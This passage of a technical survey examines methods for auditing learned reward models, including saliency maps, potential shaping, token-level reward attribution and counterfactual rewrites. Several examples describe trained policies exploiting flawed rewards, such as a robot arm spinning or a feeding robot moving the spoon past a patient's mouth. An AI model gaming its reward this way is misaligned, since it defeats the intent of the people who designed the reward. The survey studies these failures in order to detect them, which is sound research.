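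Breakout and Seaquest both display a score, but Breakout updates it one time step after the reward, while Seaquest updates it immediately. The Seaquest model could therefore predict the reward from a change in the score's pixels without recognising any digits. When the researchers removed the score display from both games, the Breakout model's outputs stayed correct, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

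*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already blacked out the score in all seven of its Atari games, because a model could use it to infer the reward. The 2019 paper with the occlusion maps also hid the score, and its Seaquest reward model then depended mostly on the submarine and nearby enemies. In less familiar tasks, developers may not know what to hide, and a saliency map could help them find it.

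Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT and Guided Grad-CAM, and found that these methods performed poorly in this setting. They report no measurements, so this is weak evidence against the methods, but it fits the later trigger experiments by Casper and colleagues, in which only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector.

### Policies that the maps did not predict

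The gridworld model's mistake did not matter much. When the researchers put goals in both corners at once, the learned reward for reaching a goal fell from 1 to about 0, and the learned reward for other moves fell from 0 to slightly less than 0. Yet a policy trained on the learned reward in this new gridworld earned almost as much true reward as a policy trained on the true reward.

For Atari, they trained policies for 10 million time steps and measured the return, which is the total true reward in a game.

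| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score from the screen took away the Seaquest reward model's most important feature, but the policy trained on the learned reward still had a return of 540, compared with 934 for the policy trained on the true reward. This was a larger share of the true-reward return than when the score was displayed. Without the score, the return from training on the learned reward fell by 24 per cent in Seaquest and by 37 per cent in Breakout, although only the Seaquest model depended on the score display.

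These comparisons are rough because the table gives no error bars. Removing the display also nearly halved the return of the Seaquest policy trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display. That policy may have used the display to choose its moves, or the drop may be due to chance in training. Still, the occlusion maps would have led an auditor to expect trouble in Seaquest and none in Breakout, and the returns don't show that pattern. Even with the score displayed, the sensible-looking Breakout reward produced a policy with less than half the return of one trained on the true reward.

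*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) contains even starker mismatches between how sensible the maps looked and how well the policies performed. In Hero, the occlusion maps highlighted the player's character and the nearby walls, which seems reasonable, but the policy scored 0 points, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert, the paper describes the maps as hard to interpret, yet the policy scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. The policy had learned a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

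### Different rewards with the same best policy

A saliency map treats every change in the reward as important, but many changes have no effect on the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two reward functions A and B equivalent if

R_B(s, a, s′) = λ · R_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action that takes the agent from state s to state s′, and λ is any positive number. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is called potential shaping. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other added term may change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

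The proof works because the added terms cancel. Over T steps they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term on the right approaches zero as the episode gets longer, and is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change.

Suppose an agent in a corridor starts two squares from a goal and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal.

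| Distances along the path | Return, original reward | Return, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.900 | 2.900 |
| 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.729 | 2.729 |

Shaping adds 2 to both paths, so the direct path is still better by 0.171, but the attributions are completely different. For a move that doesn't reach the goal, the original reward and its gradients are 0. The shaped reward for the same move is d − 0.9d′, where d is the distance to the goal before the move and d′ the distance after it. Its gradient is +1 with respect to d and −0.9 with respect to d′. The agent gains nothing by moving away from the goal, because the penalty for doing so cancels the later gain, but an auditor who saw the +1 might conclude that the model rewards being far from the goal.

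Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every attribution by the same number. The ranking of the attributions stays the same, but their sizes become hard to compare between models. This scaling does affect the policy in the usual training of language models, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty β for moving away from the starting policy.

In the gridworld with two goals, the learned reward was roughly the true reward, scaled down and then lowered by a constant. If episodes never end, a constant shift is a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. If episodes end at the goal, the constant matters, but a small cost for every step only gives the agent more incentive to reach the goal quickly. Michaud and colleagues say that learned rewards can "get lucky", and this one did because its error was a cost, whereas a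 constant bonus for every step could have taught the agent to stay away from the goal.

More training data won't necessarily remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons of whole episodes can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, if every starting state has the same potential. Comparisons of short fragments can distinguish them, because fragments may start in any state. Learning from demonstrations leaves a similar ambiguity, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms for a broad class of environments.

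### When the environment changes

An auditor can't dismiss a strange attribution just because the policy does well. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object to the gridworld that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent following their learned reward would go straight to this object and earn no true reward.

Gleave and colleagues give an even simpler example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned to rank C above B. The agent still goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state for the user.

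The change in the environment can also be small. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for both outcomes, and another gives 101 for X and −99 for Y. Both average 1, so they lead to the same best policy. If X becomes 90 per cent likely, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 81. Skalse and colleagues show that for every action whose outcome probabilities change, the new average could be any number. A saliency map would show that the second function depends heavily on the outcome. That dependence affects the best policy only in the second environment, so the auditor has to know where the developer will use the reward.

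### The prompt constant in language

When a language model responds to a prompt, the prompt serves as the starting state because the policy can't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the proof for a related training objective. For a given prompt, the function's value is the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry rewards, and adding the function can change the attributions to words in the prompt.

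Let u = 1 if the prompt contains the word "urgent", and c = 1 if the response is concise. The table compares three reward functions on a prompt that contains "urgent". The last two columns give the occlusion score of "urgent".

| Reward function | Concise response | Long response | Margin | Score of "urgent", from the concise response's reward | Score of "urgent", from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
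| 2c | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2c + 3u | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| c + cu | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two functions express the same preferences for every prompt and would train the same policy. But in the second, "urgent" scores 3, while being concise scores 2, so an auditor might report that this model is unusually sensitive to urgency. Urgency affects the preference for concise responses only in the third function, where the word scores just 1.

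Attributing the margin between two responses to the same prompt avoids the problem, as the last column shows. The auditor can also subtract the average reward of several responses to the prompt from each response's reward. For the first two functions, this gives +1 for the concise response and −1 for the long one. The auditor must recompute the average after deleting a word from the prompt, or the constant will return.

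The constant does matter when a developer compares rewards across prompts. A developer who discards every response that scores below 4 would keep the concise response under the second function but no responses under the first.

### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose replacing a reward function with the simplest equivalent one before anyone looks at it. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the learned reward and adjust Φ by gradient descent to make the result as simple as possible. They have two main measures of simplicity:

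- **Sparsity** is high when the average absolute reward is small, so that most moves earn close to nothing.
- **Smoothness** is high when the reward changes little from one move to the next.

In the corridor example, maximising sparsity would favour a potential equal to the distance. This cancels the shaping and leaves a single reward of 1 at the goal.

Preprocessing worked well on rewards that the researchers had deliberately disguised. In a 10-by-10 gridworld, they took a simple reward for reaching a goal and added shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular diagonal path, even though that reward was not sparse.

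Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave trained some gridworld reward models on simulated preference comparisons and others on demonstrations. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the models trained on preferences, but these models still looked very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Preprocessing worked better for mountain car, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. It made the learned rewards much simpler, though some noise remained.

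Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably consists of real errors in the learned rewards. Their conclusion is reasonable because preprocessing had removed artificial shaping from error-free rewards in the same environments. If they are right, preprocessing can help an auditor separate harmless complexity from mistakes.

The method has two weaknesses. Shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so two equivalent rewards may still produce different policies in practice. The researchers judged simplicity from their own plots and did not test whether the plots helped other people find more flaws. They suggest adapting the method to saliency maps by making the gradients sparse, but did not try this.

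Michaud and colleagues suggested starting instead with a distance between reward functions, which Gleave and colleagues designed to be zero for equivalent rewards. Computing it requires a second reward function, and the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the calculation also evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values can be inaccurate. LIME and SHAP have the same weakness.

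### A faint gradient and a ruined policy

The Seaquest model depended heavily on a feature that seems to have mattered little for the policy. The reverse can also happen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 preference pairs for Reacher, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. The model predicted 97 per cent of new preferences correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast. That policy succeeded 10 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward.

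The learned reward gave the spinning policy 45.0 points and the successful one only 3.4, so the fault lay in the reward model rather than in the policy's training. Gradient saliency showed that the learned reward increased slightly with the speed of each joint. Speed had been weakly correlated with reward in the training data. A slope of 0.01 adds 0.01 points at a speed of 1 but a full point at a speed of 100, and training rewards the policy for reaching that speed.

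An auditor should therefore consider how far a policy could push each feature, as well as how steep the gradient is. Tien and colleagues found the range of speeds by training the policy first, so they were using their saliency map to explain a failure they had already seen. They then tested the explanation by training a new reward model without joint speeds and other irrelevant features in its input, and the policy's performance improved drastically.

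The same remedy did not help in a task where a robot feeds a patient. The reward model had learned to reward a lower *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A map that highlighted the spoon's position would have looked sensible, because that position is relevant to the task.

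### Turning a map into a test

Saliency maps had already misled researchers who studied game-playing policies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about policies from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. The papers reported further experiments for only three of the claims.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by changing the state of a game. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Changing the displayed score made the policy play worse, and some changes did much more harm than others, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The researchers also measured no substantial relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close. They recommend using saliency maps to explore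 ideas rather than to explain behaviour. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), exploration is still the maps' main use in this field.

In the gridworld experiment, the researchers used attribution to form the hypothesis that the reward depended only on the picture after the move. They turned this into a rule that predicted the reward for hand-made pictures the model had never seen, a test that could have proved them wrong. Michaud and colleagues recommend using attribution to form hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them, because maps are quick to produce while good test inputs take time to build.

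A test like this on a reward model shows only how the reward changes. To find out whether the flaw matters, the developer also has to train a policy on the reward, preferably in the deployment environment. An auditor of a language reward model can measure changes in reward by rewriting responses, but still needs good guesses about what to rewrite.

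## Word scores and component scores in language reward models

Scoring how much each word of a response contributes to its reward could suggest what to rewrite. But so far, researchers seem to have computed these scores for language reward models mainly to train policies faster, and they have judged the scores by how well the training went.

### Sharing one reward among the tokens

A reward model scores a finished response, so a policy in training usually receives the whole reward at the last token. If a 300-token answer scores badly because of one false sentence, the reward doesn't show which sentence lowered the score. Koo and colleagues tried to fix this by using SHAP or LIME to divide the reward among the tokens.

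They illustrate the method with the sentence "I like apples" and invented rewards for every way of masking its words:

| Words left in place | Reward |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| all three | 2.1 |

The words can be added in six orders. "Apples" adds 1.2 points in five of them and 1.0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1.17. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 0.32 for "I".

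Long responses have too many subsets to calculate Shapley values this way, so Koo and colleagues compute Owen values. This method groups neighbouring tokens and considers only the orders that keep each group together, which cuts the number of calculations to about the square of the response's length. Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues say the two are equal. In their own example, if "I" and "like" form a group, "apples" has to come first or last. It adds 1.2 points either way, so its Owen value is 1.20, while its Shapley value is 1.17.

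The scores then go through a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

share of token i = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

Each token receives its share of the reward. In the example, "I", "like" and "apples" receive 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05 points.

Koo and colleagues trained policies on two datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, they used a policy with 7 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. For UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from AI feedback, the policy had 3 billion and the reward model 1 billion. In some runs, they set the weight of each kind of score using an automatic search with 25 trials, based on the average reward for held-out prompts. The table shows the average reward on test prompts, and how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's answers to those of the same model before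 reinforcement learning.

| How training divides the reward | HH-RLHF, reward | HH-RLHF, win rate | UltraFeedback, reward | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the last token | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| By attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| By SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| By LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| By SHAP and LIME, searched weights | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
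| By SHAP, LIME and attention, searched weights | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

SHAP alone raised the win rate by 5 points on HH-RLHF and lowered it by 4 points on UltraFeedback. SHAP and LIME together beat ordinary training on every measure in the table. Adding attention made the results worse. The search could have avoided this by giving attention no weight, so 25 trials were probably too few. The results have no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

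Nearly all the versions gave a lot of credit to the response's final token. Koo and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward model produces its score at that token. An auditor can learn about the model's architecture from this pattern, but not which content the model rewards.

### Why better training is weak evidence of faithfulness

Koo and colleagues also give a proof that dividing the reward in this way doesn't change the best policy, provided that the attribution method is additive, meaning that it explains a reward as a baseline plus one number per token. The proof uses potential shaping, with the running total of the token scores as the potential. It has a gap, because a potential can depend only on the text so far, but SHAP computes its scores from the finished text.

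Much the same conclusion follows from a simpler argument. SHAP's token scores sum to the response's reward minus the reward of the fully masked text. If the fully masked text always gets the same reward, a policy that receives the scores one at a time gets the usual total minus a constant, so the same response is still best. LIME's scores don't have to sum to the reward, so the argument is only approximate for LIME.

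With the softmax, the argument that the best policy is preserved no longer depends on the attribution method. The shares always sum to 1, so the policy receives the full reward whether the scores are SHAP values or random numbers.

Any benefit must therefore come from faster or steadier learning. Faithful scores might help with that, but so might almost any division that spreads the reward out. Attention weights beat plain SHAP on two of the four measures in the table. Koo and colleagues could have separated these explanations by training a policy on a random division of the reward, but they report no such comparison.

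### Gradient scores that lose their signs

SHAP and LIME have to run the reward model many times per response, which makes training slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, need only one backward pass. Their reward comes from a judge, a language model that reads a response and a criterion and answers "true" or "false". They take the gradient of the log-probability of that answer with respect to each token's embedding and multiply it by the embedding. A softmax then turns these scores into shares, with a temperature τ that controls how unequal they are:

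share of token t = exp(bₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(bₖ/τ), where bₜ = gradient at token t · embedding of token t

The softmax makes every share positive, so it hides which tokens lowered the score. The earlier reward for replies to complaints, r = 3a + 5b − 4ab, gives 4 to a reply with both an apology and a solution. Gradient times input gives the apology −1 and the solution +1. With τ = 1, the softmax turns these into shares of 12 and 88 per cent. The apology therefore receives 0.48 points, even though deleting it would raise the reward.

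The Shapley values for this reply were +1 and +3. After the softmax they also become 0.48 and 3.52 points, because the shares depend only on the difference between the scores. Gradient times input and the Shapley value disagreed about whether the apology helped or hurt, but they no longer disagree after the softmax.

The softmax can also hide how much a word matters. Suppose one word in a response scores 0.5 and every other word scores 0.01. Its score is 50 times theirs, but with τ = 1 its share is only 1.6 times theirs. Smaller differences may be useful in training, where a few badly wrong scores could do damage, but an auditor should look at the raw scores.

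Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared Grad2Reward with standard training for three policies, four sets of medical and scientific questions, and two graders. Grad2Reward scored higher in all 24 comparisons. The largest gain was on the RaR-Medicine questions, where a policy with 8 billion parameters scored 62.1 with Grad2Reward and 56.7 with standard training.

They also tried only the size of the gradient, which ignores direction from the start. They report that this consistently beat standard training too, but the row labelled standard training in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with standard training's actual scores, gradient size did better on two sets of questions and worse on the other two. This suggests that the signed scores contain useful information, even though the softmax makes them all positive.

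For mathematics, Zhang, Lu and colleagues replaced the judge with a model that outputs a single score, which is closer to an ordinary reward model. According to their algorithm, each response gets one extra point on top of its score, and the softmax divides that point among the tokens. Even in a response with a very low score, the tokens that lowered it therefore receive a small bonus. The method still matched or beat three specially trained reward models on five of six benchmarks, although its lead on one of them, a 30-question exam, was only a single question (16.6 to 13.3 per cent).

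Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the fall in reward when a padding token takes its place. This is occlusion with padding as the baseline. Padding tokens normally fill up unused space in a batch of texts, so they carry little meaning, but the model has a real embedding for them. To avoid a separate run for every token, Wu and colleagues estimate the influence from one gradient:

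influence of token i ≈ gradient at token i · (embedding of token i − embedding of padding)

The P2T method works with process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Each token in a step gets the step's reward R plus ½ · w · R, where w is the token's share of the step's total influence, ignoring signs.

Suppose a faulty step has a reward of −1 and three tokens with influences of −0.6, +0.4 and 0. The method gives them −1.3, −1.2 and −1.0. The +0.4 token made the step better, but it gets a heavier penalty than the token that made no difference. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the signs of the influences, which would give −1.3, −0.8 and −1.0, but training with it gave worse results.

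| Reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Plus the reward for each step | 50.6 |
| Plus P2T, ignoring signs | 53.8 |
| Plus P2T, respecting signs | 52.6 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative parts may not balance within a step. Whatever the reason, the version that conveyed less about what the reward model computed produced the better policy, so it would be a mistake to choose an attribution method for an audit by its results in training.

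The average also depended on the baseline. Replacing padding with an all-zero embedding lowered it to 51.4. Using the token that marks the end of a chatbot's turn lowered it to 50.3, slightly below the result without any token scores. Wu and colleagues think this token misleads the reward model because it signals a completed answer.

An auditor doesn't need the gradient estimate. Replacing each token in turn takes 300 runs for a 300-token response, which is far too slow for training but manageable for a sample of a few hundred responses. The auditor could also compare the estimates with the exact results on a few responses and, if the two agree, use the estimates for the rest.

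### A reward model that seems to understand context

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, did use word scores to explain a reward model. Most of their work concerns accuracy. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF and gave each one four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. For the best model, based on the text encoder DeBERTa, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. (This measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.)

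Oprea and Bâra then computed word scores for two preference pairs and concluded that the model relies on supportive, safe framing in context rather than on isolated keywords. In one pair, a user says they feel better when drunk. The preferred reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol, while the rejected reply expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. SHAP gave "alcohol" +0.72 and "mindfulness" +0.29 in the preferred reply, but gave "alcohol" only +0.14 in the rejected one. They argue that "alcohol" scored well in the preferred reply because it appeared in a corrective context.

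This could be right, but the scores would look much the same if the model rewarded words like "mindfulness", "calm" and "breaths" wherever they appeared, and rewarded "alcohol" because the user had mentioned it. Scoring a reply such as "Mindfulness and deep breaths won't calm you down, so have more alcohol." would test this directly. If that reply got a high reward, the model would be relying on keywords.

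The two methods also ranked different words first, "calm" for LIME and "alcohol" for SHAP. SHAP gave "using" exactly the same score as "mindfulness", and "deep" the same score as "breaths". The software had probably grouped neighbouring words and split the credit equally. If so, the score for "using" doesn't measure that word's own effect.

The other pair is two suggestions for pranks on a schoolmate, for which Oprea and Bâra report only LIME scores. All the listed words in both replies had negative scores, and the largest was −0.0035 for "gullible" in the *preferred* reply. Oprea and Bâra's explanation is that the model tolerates implied harm better than crude humiliation. But the largest score is only about a twenty-fifth of the largest in the drinking example, so the scores may be noise, and the opposite ranking could have been explained just as well.

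Oprea and Bâra tested the four extra inputs by training models with one of them at a time, and toxicity helped most. This shows which inputs improve accuracy, but they did not check the word scores with a deletion test, word swap or random control, and they leave causal methods to future work. Their claim about context is therefore a hypothesis worth testing.

### Splitting the reward among internal components

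The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) attributes a reward model's rewards to parts of the network instead of words. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token. In every layer, an attention block adds to these numbers using information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds to them by processing each token separately. After the last layer, the reward model multiplies the final token's list by a fixed list of weights w and sums the results.

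Because the blocks only add to the list, the reward splits into one term per block:

reward = w · (starting list) + Σ over layers [ w · (attention output) + w · (MLP output) ] + constant

If a block adds 3 and 1 at two places where the weights are 2 and −1, it contributes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 points. Nadaf applied this calculation to two openly available reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers and 64 blocks, two per layer.

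The split that Nadaf calls exact is exact only for a simplified model. It leaves out the rescaling that both networks apply to the list just before computing the reward. ArmoRM also scores 19 separate qualities and combines the scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, but Nadaf replaces this step with a plain average of the 19 lists of weights.

By this measure, the reward comes mostly from the end of the network. Nadaf analysed 200 preference pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every category.

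Nadaf then ranked the same blocks by activation patching, copying each block's output for the rejected response into the model's run on the preferred one. If the blocks that contributed most were also the most causally important, the two rankings should have matched. The table shows their rank correlation.

| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
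| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, followed by the two MLPs before it. When patched, the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.31 points, followed by the second at 11.53, and the late MLPs had almost no effect.

### How both rankings can be right

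Nadaf attributes this to redundancy. If a late block stops working, others can do its job, but no later part of the network can recover what an early block failed to provide. For example, a network might have three blocks in a row. Block A detects whether the response answers the question and passes this on, without adding anything to the reward. Block B adds 3 points if the question was answered. Block C adds those points if B should have added them but didn't.

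| Block | Contribution to the reward | Fall in reward when the block fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are correct. The contributions show where the points enter the sum, and the effects of failure show which block is necessary for the reward. An auditor could not remove this reward by disabling B, because C would restore it.

Redundancy can't explain the result for the *last* MLP, however, because no later block can compensate for it. If its contributions to the two responses differ by 5.60, then replacing its output at the final token with its output at the rejected response's final token should lower the reward by about 5.60, apart from the effect of the rescaling.

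The more likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies outputs position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original output. The model computes the reward from that token, and nothing after the last MLP carries information between tokens, so the patch can't change the reward. If the preferred response is shorter, its final token receives an output from the middle of the rejected response.

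The first MLP's huge effect is also suspicious. For helpfulness pairs, Skywork's average reward gap between the two responses was 6.4 points. A patch that made the model treat the preferred response like the rejected one should change the reward by roughly that much, but this one changed it by 30.31 points. In the first layer, an MLP's output depends heavily on the word at that position, so the patch combined one response's words with processed versions of another's, which no real text would do. The patch may have disrupted how the model processes text in general rather than its preference. *reward-lens* includes a tool that flags unnatural patches like this, but Nadaf reports no results from it for these pairs.

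The evidence is also thin. Nadaf, the paper's author, ran the patching comparison on only one preference pair per category and model, for a total of six comparisons. Nadaf acknowledges this but considers the conclusion robust because none of the six correlations was strongly positive. A full set of patches for one pair took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so 200 pairs would take about four days. A test of that size would be worth running, preferably with responses of equal length that differ in only a few words, so that the positions match.

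A larger study of this kind still wouldn't test SHAP or LIME on words. It also wouldn't help much in finding a flaw, because "the last MLP" is not a property of a response that anyone could object to. The general warning is still sound, and it is consistent with the weak correlation between SHAP scores and interventions on sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2. But it doesn't apply to every attribution method, since gradients helped an auditor find the fields that mattered in the decision-rule benchmark.

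### Concept directions that resemble a causal test

Nadaf also looked for concepts inside the models. The library uses contrasting responses to extract a direction for a concept such as agreement or verbosity. A direction is a pattern of changes in the list of numbers. The library then adds varying amounts of this pattern to the list and measures the change in reward. In Skywork, the reward rose linearly with the amount added. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the concepts are directions in the network.

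The straight lines may simply result from arithmetic. If the library adds the pattern shortly before the final step, the reward must rise in proportion to the pattern's alignment with w, whatever the pattern means. Consistent with this, the slope for all six concepts was between 2.8 and 2.9 times the alignment with w, and confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, both raised the reward. Agreement had the steepest slope, but when Nadaf scored two pairs of actual responses, Skywork scored an honest correction well above flattering agreement. Two pairs are weak evidence, but they do test the model on real text.

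### Building the reward from sparse autoencoder features

*reward-lens* can also split an existing model's reward among the features of a sparse autoencoder, although Nadaf has not yet run that experiment. The split would be approximate, because autoencoders reproduce a model's activations imperfectly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) introduces SARM, a new reward model that avoids this approximation by computing its reward from the autoencoder's features.

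They build it in two stages:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using ordinary web text. They use only the last token of each sentence, hoping to get features that describe whole sentences rather than single words.
2. They discard the layers above the middle, freeze the autoencoder, and put a single weight on each of its features. They then train these weights and the lower layers on preference pairs in the usual way.

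The reward is

r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is how active feature i is at the last token of the response, and wᵢ is its weight. For the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once. If a feature has an activation of 100 and a weight of +0.0007, it contributes 0.07 points. Nobody has to estimate this or choose among attribution methods, because the model computes its reward as exactly this sum.

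SARM showed no loss of accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the largest version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model that Nadaf studied and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. The score fell to 68.4 when a random layer replaced the trained autoencoder. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust the model's preferences. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. The rewards for good responses to safety prompts rose, while the rewards for everything else hardly changed. Because the reward is a simple sum, changing the weight had to change the reward wherever the feature was active, so the experiment mainly shows that the feature is active in the right places. Even that is uncertain, because "everything else" combined bad responses to safety prompts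 with responses to all other prompts, and averaging them could have hidden a rise in the rewards for the bad responses.

Knowing what the features mean is harder. GPT-4o wrote a description of each one after reading passages that activated it, and some fit badly. Feature 13950, labelled "derogatory and offensive", was active for a mild joke about a bartender and some sausages. Feature 60427, labelled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight. Its examples include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also the line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

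Training may also have changed what the features respond to. The autoencoder learned its features from the original Llama and then stayed fixed while training changed the layers beneath it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues wrote the labels after this training, so the labels describe the finished model, but the researchers don't report whether each feature still stands for a single concept. The labels also cover only features that were active on one benchmark, so a feature that responds to something rarer has no label.

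The sum also starts halfway through the network, so it shows that a feature added 0.07 points but not which words activated it. Finding those words requires attribution or rewriting again. If length and formatting are correlated in the training data, retraining could still move the weight from one to the other.

An auditor who trusted the label on feature 60427 would report that the model rewards ethical considerations, but part of what it rewards may be a polite closing line. The auditor could test this by adding that line to responses unrelated to ethics and checking whether their rewards rise.

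## Testing a reward model by rewriting the response

One way to test a reward model is to edit a response, for example by adding a polite closing line, and score it again. Michaud and colleagues ran a similar test with hand-made gridworld pictures. Like other direct queries, this method doesn't require dividing credit among the words, but the edit may change more than the property being tested. Recent studies use a language model to rewrite responses, and they differ mostly in how they handle these unwanted changes.

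### Rewrites that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues start from a preference pair and look for changes that would reverse the reward model's choice. GPT-4o rewrites each response in 15 ways, each targeting one property, such as harmlessness, correctness, appropriateness or verbosity. It first picks out the words that relate to the property, then rewrites the text around them to make the preferred response worse in that respect or the rejected response better.

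A rewrite that reverses the reward model's choice is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. Suppose the preferred response scores 4 and the other scores 3. A ruder version of the preferred response that scores 2.5 is a counterfactual, while a vaguer version that scores 3.2 is a semifactual. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69 per cent of pairs from a harmlessness dataset and 80 per cent from a helpfulness dataset. On a third dataset, with responses of about 800 words, the rate was 33 per cent. When GPT-4o made random changes instead, the rates were 22, 21 and 4 per cent, respectively.

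Rewrites can show that two models prefer the same response for different reasons. In one pair, a user wanted to know who owned a phone number, and two reward models preferred the response that declined to help. Making the refusal less polite or less assertive reversed the first model's preference. The second model's preference reversed only when the rewrite changed how the response handled private information or how informative it was. This is roughly what one would expect, since only the second model had trained on harmlessness data.

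Counting reversals is a crude measure of sensitivity, though. A rewrite that lowers the score by 1 point reverses a pair with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3, so a property may have few reversals only because its pairs had large margins. GPT-4o also had instructions to make the whole response better or worse, and on the harmlessness data it changed a large part of the text, so a reversal under "verbosity" could be due to another change.

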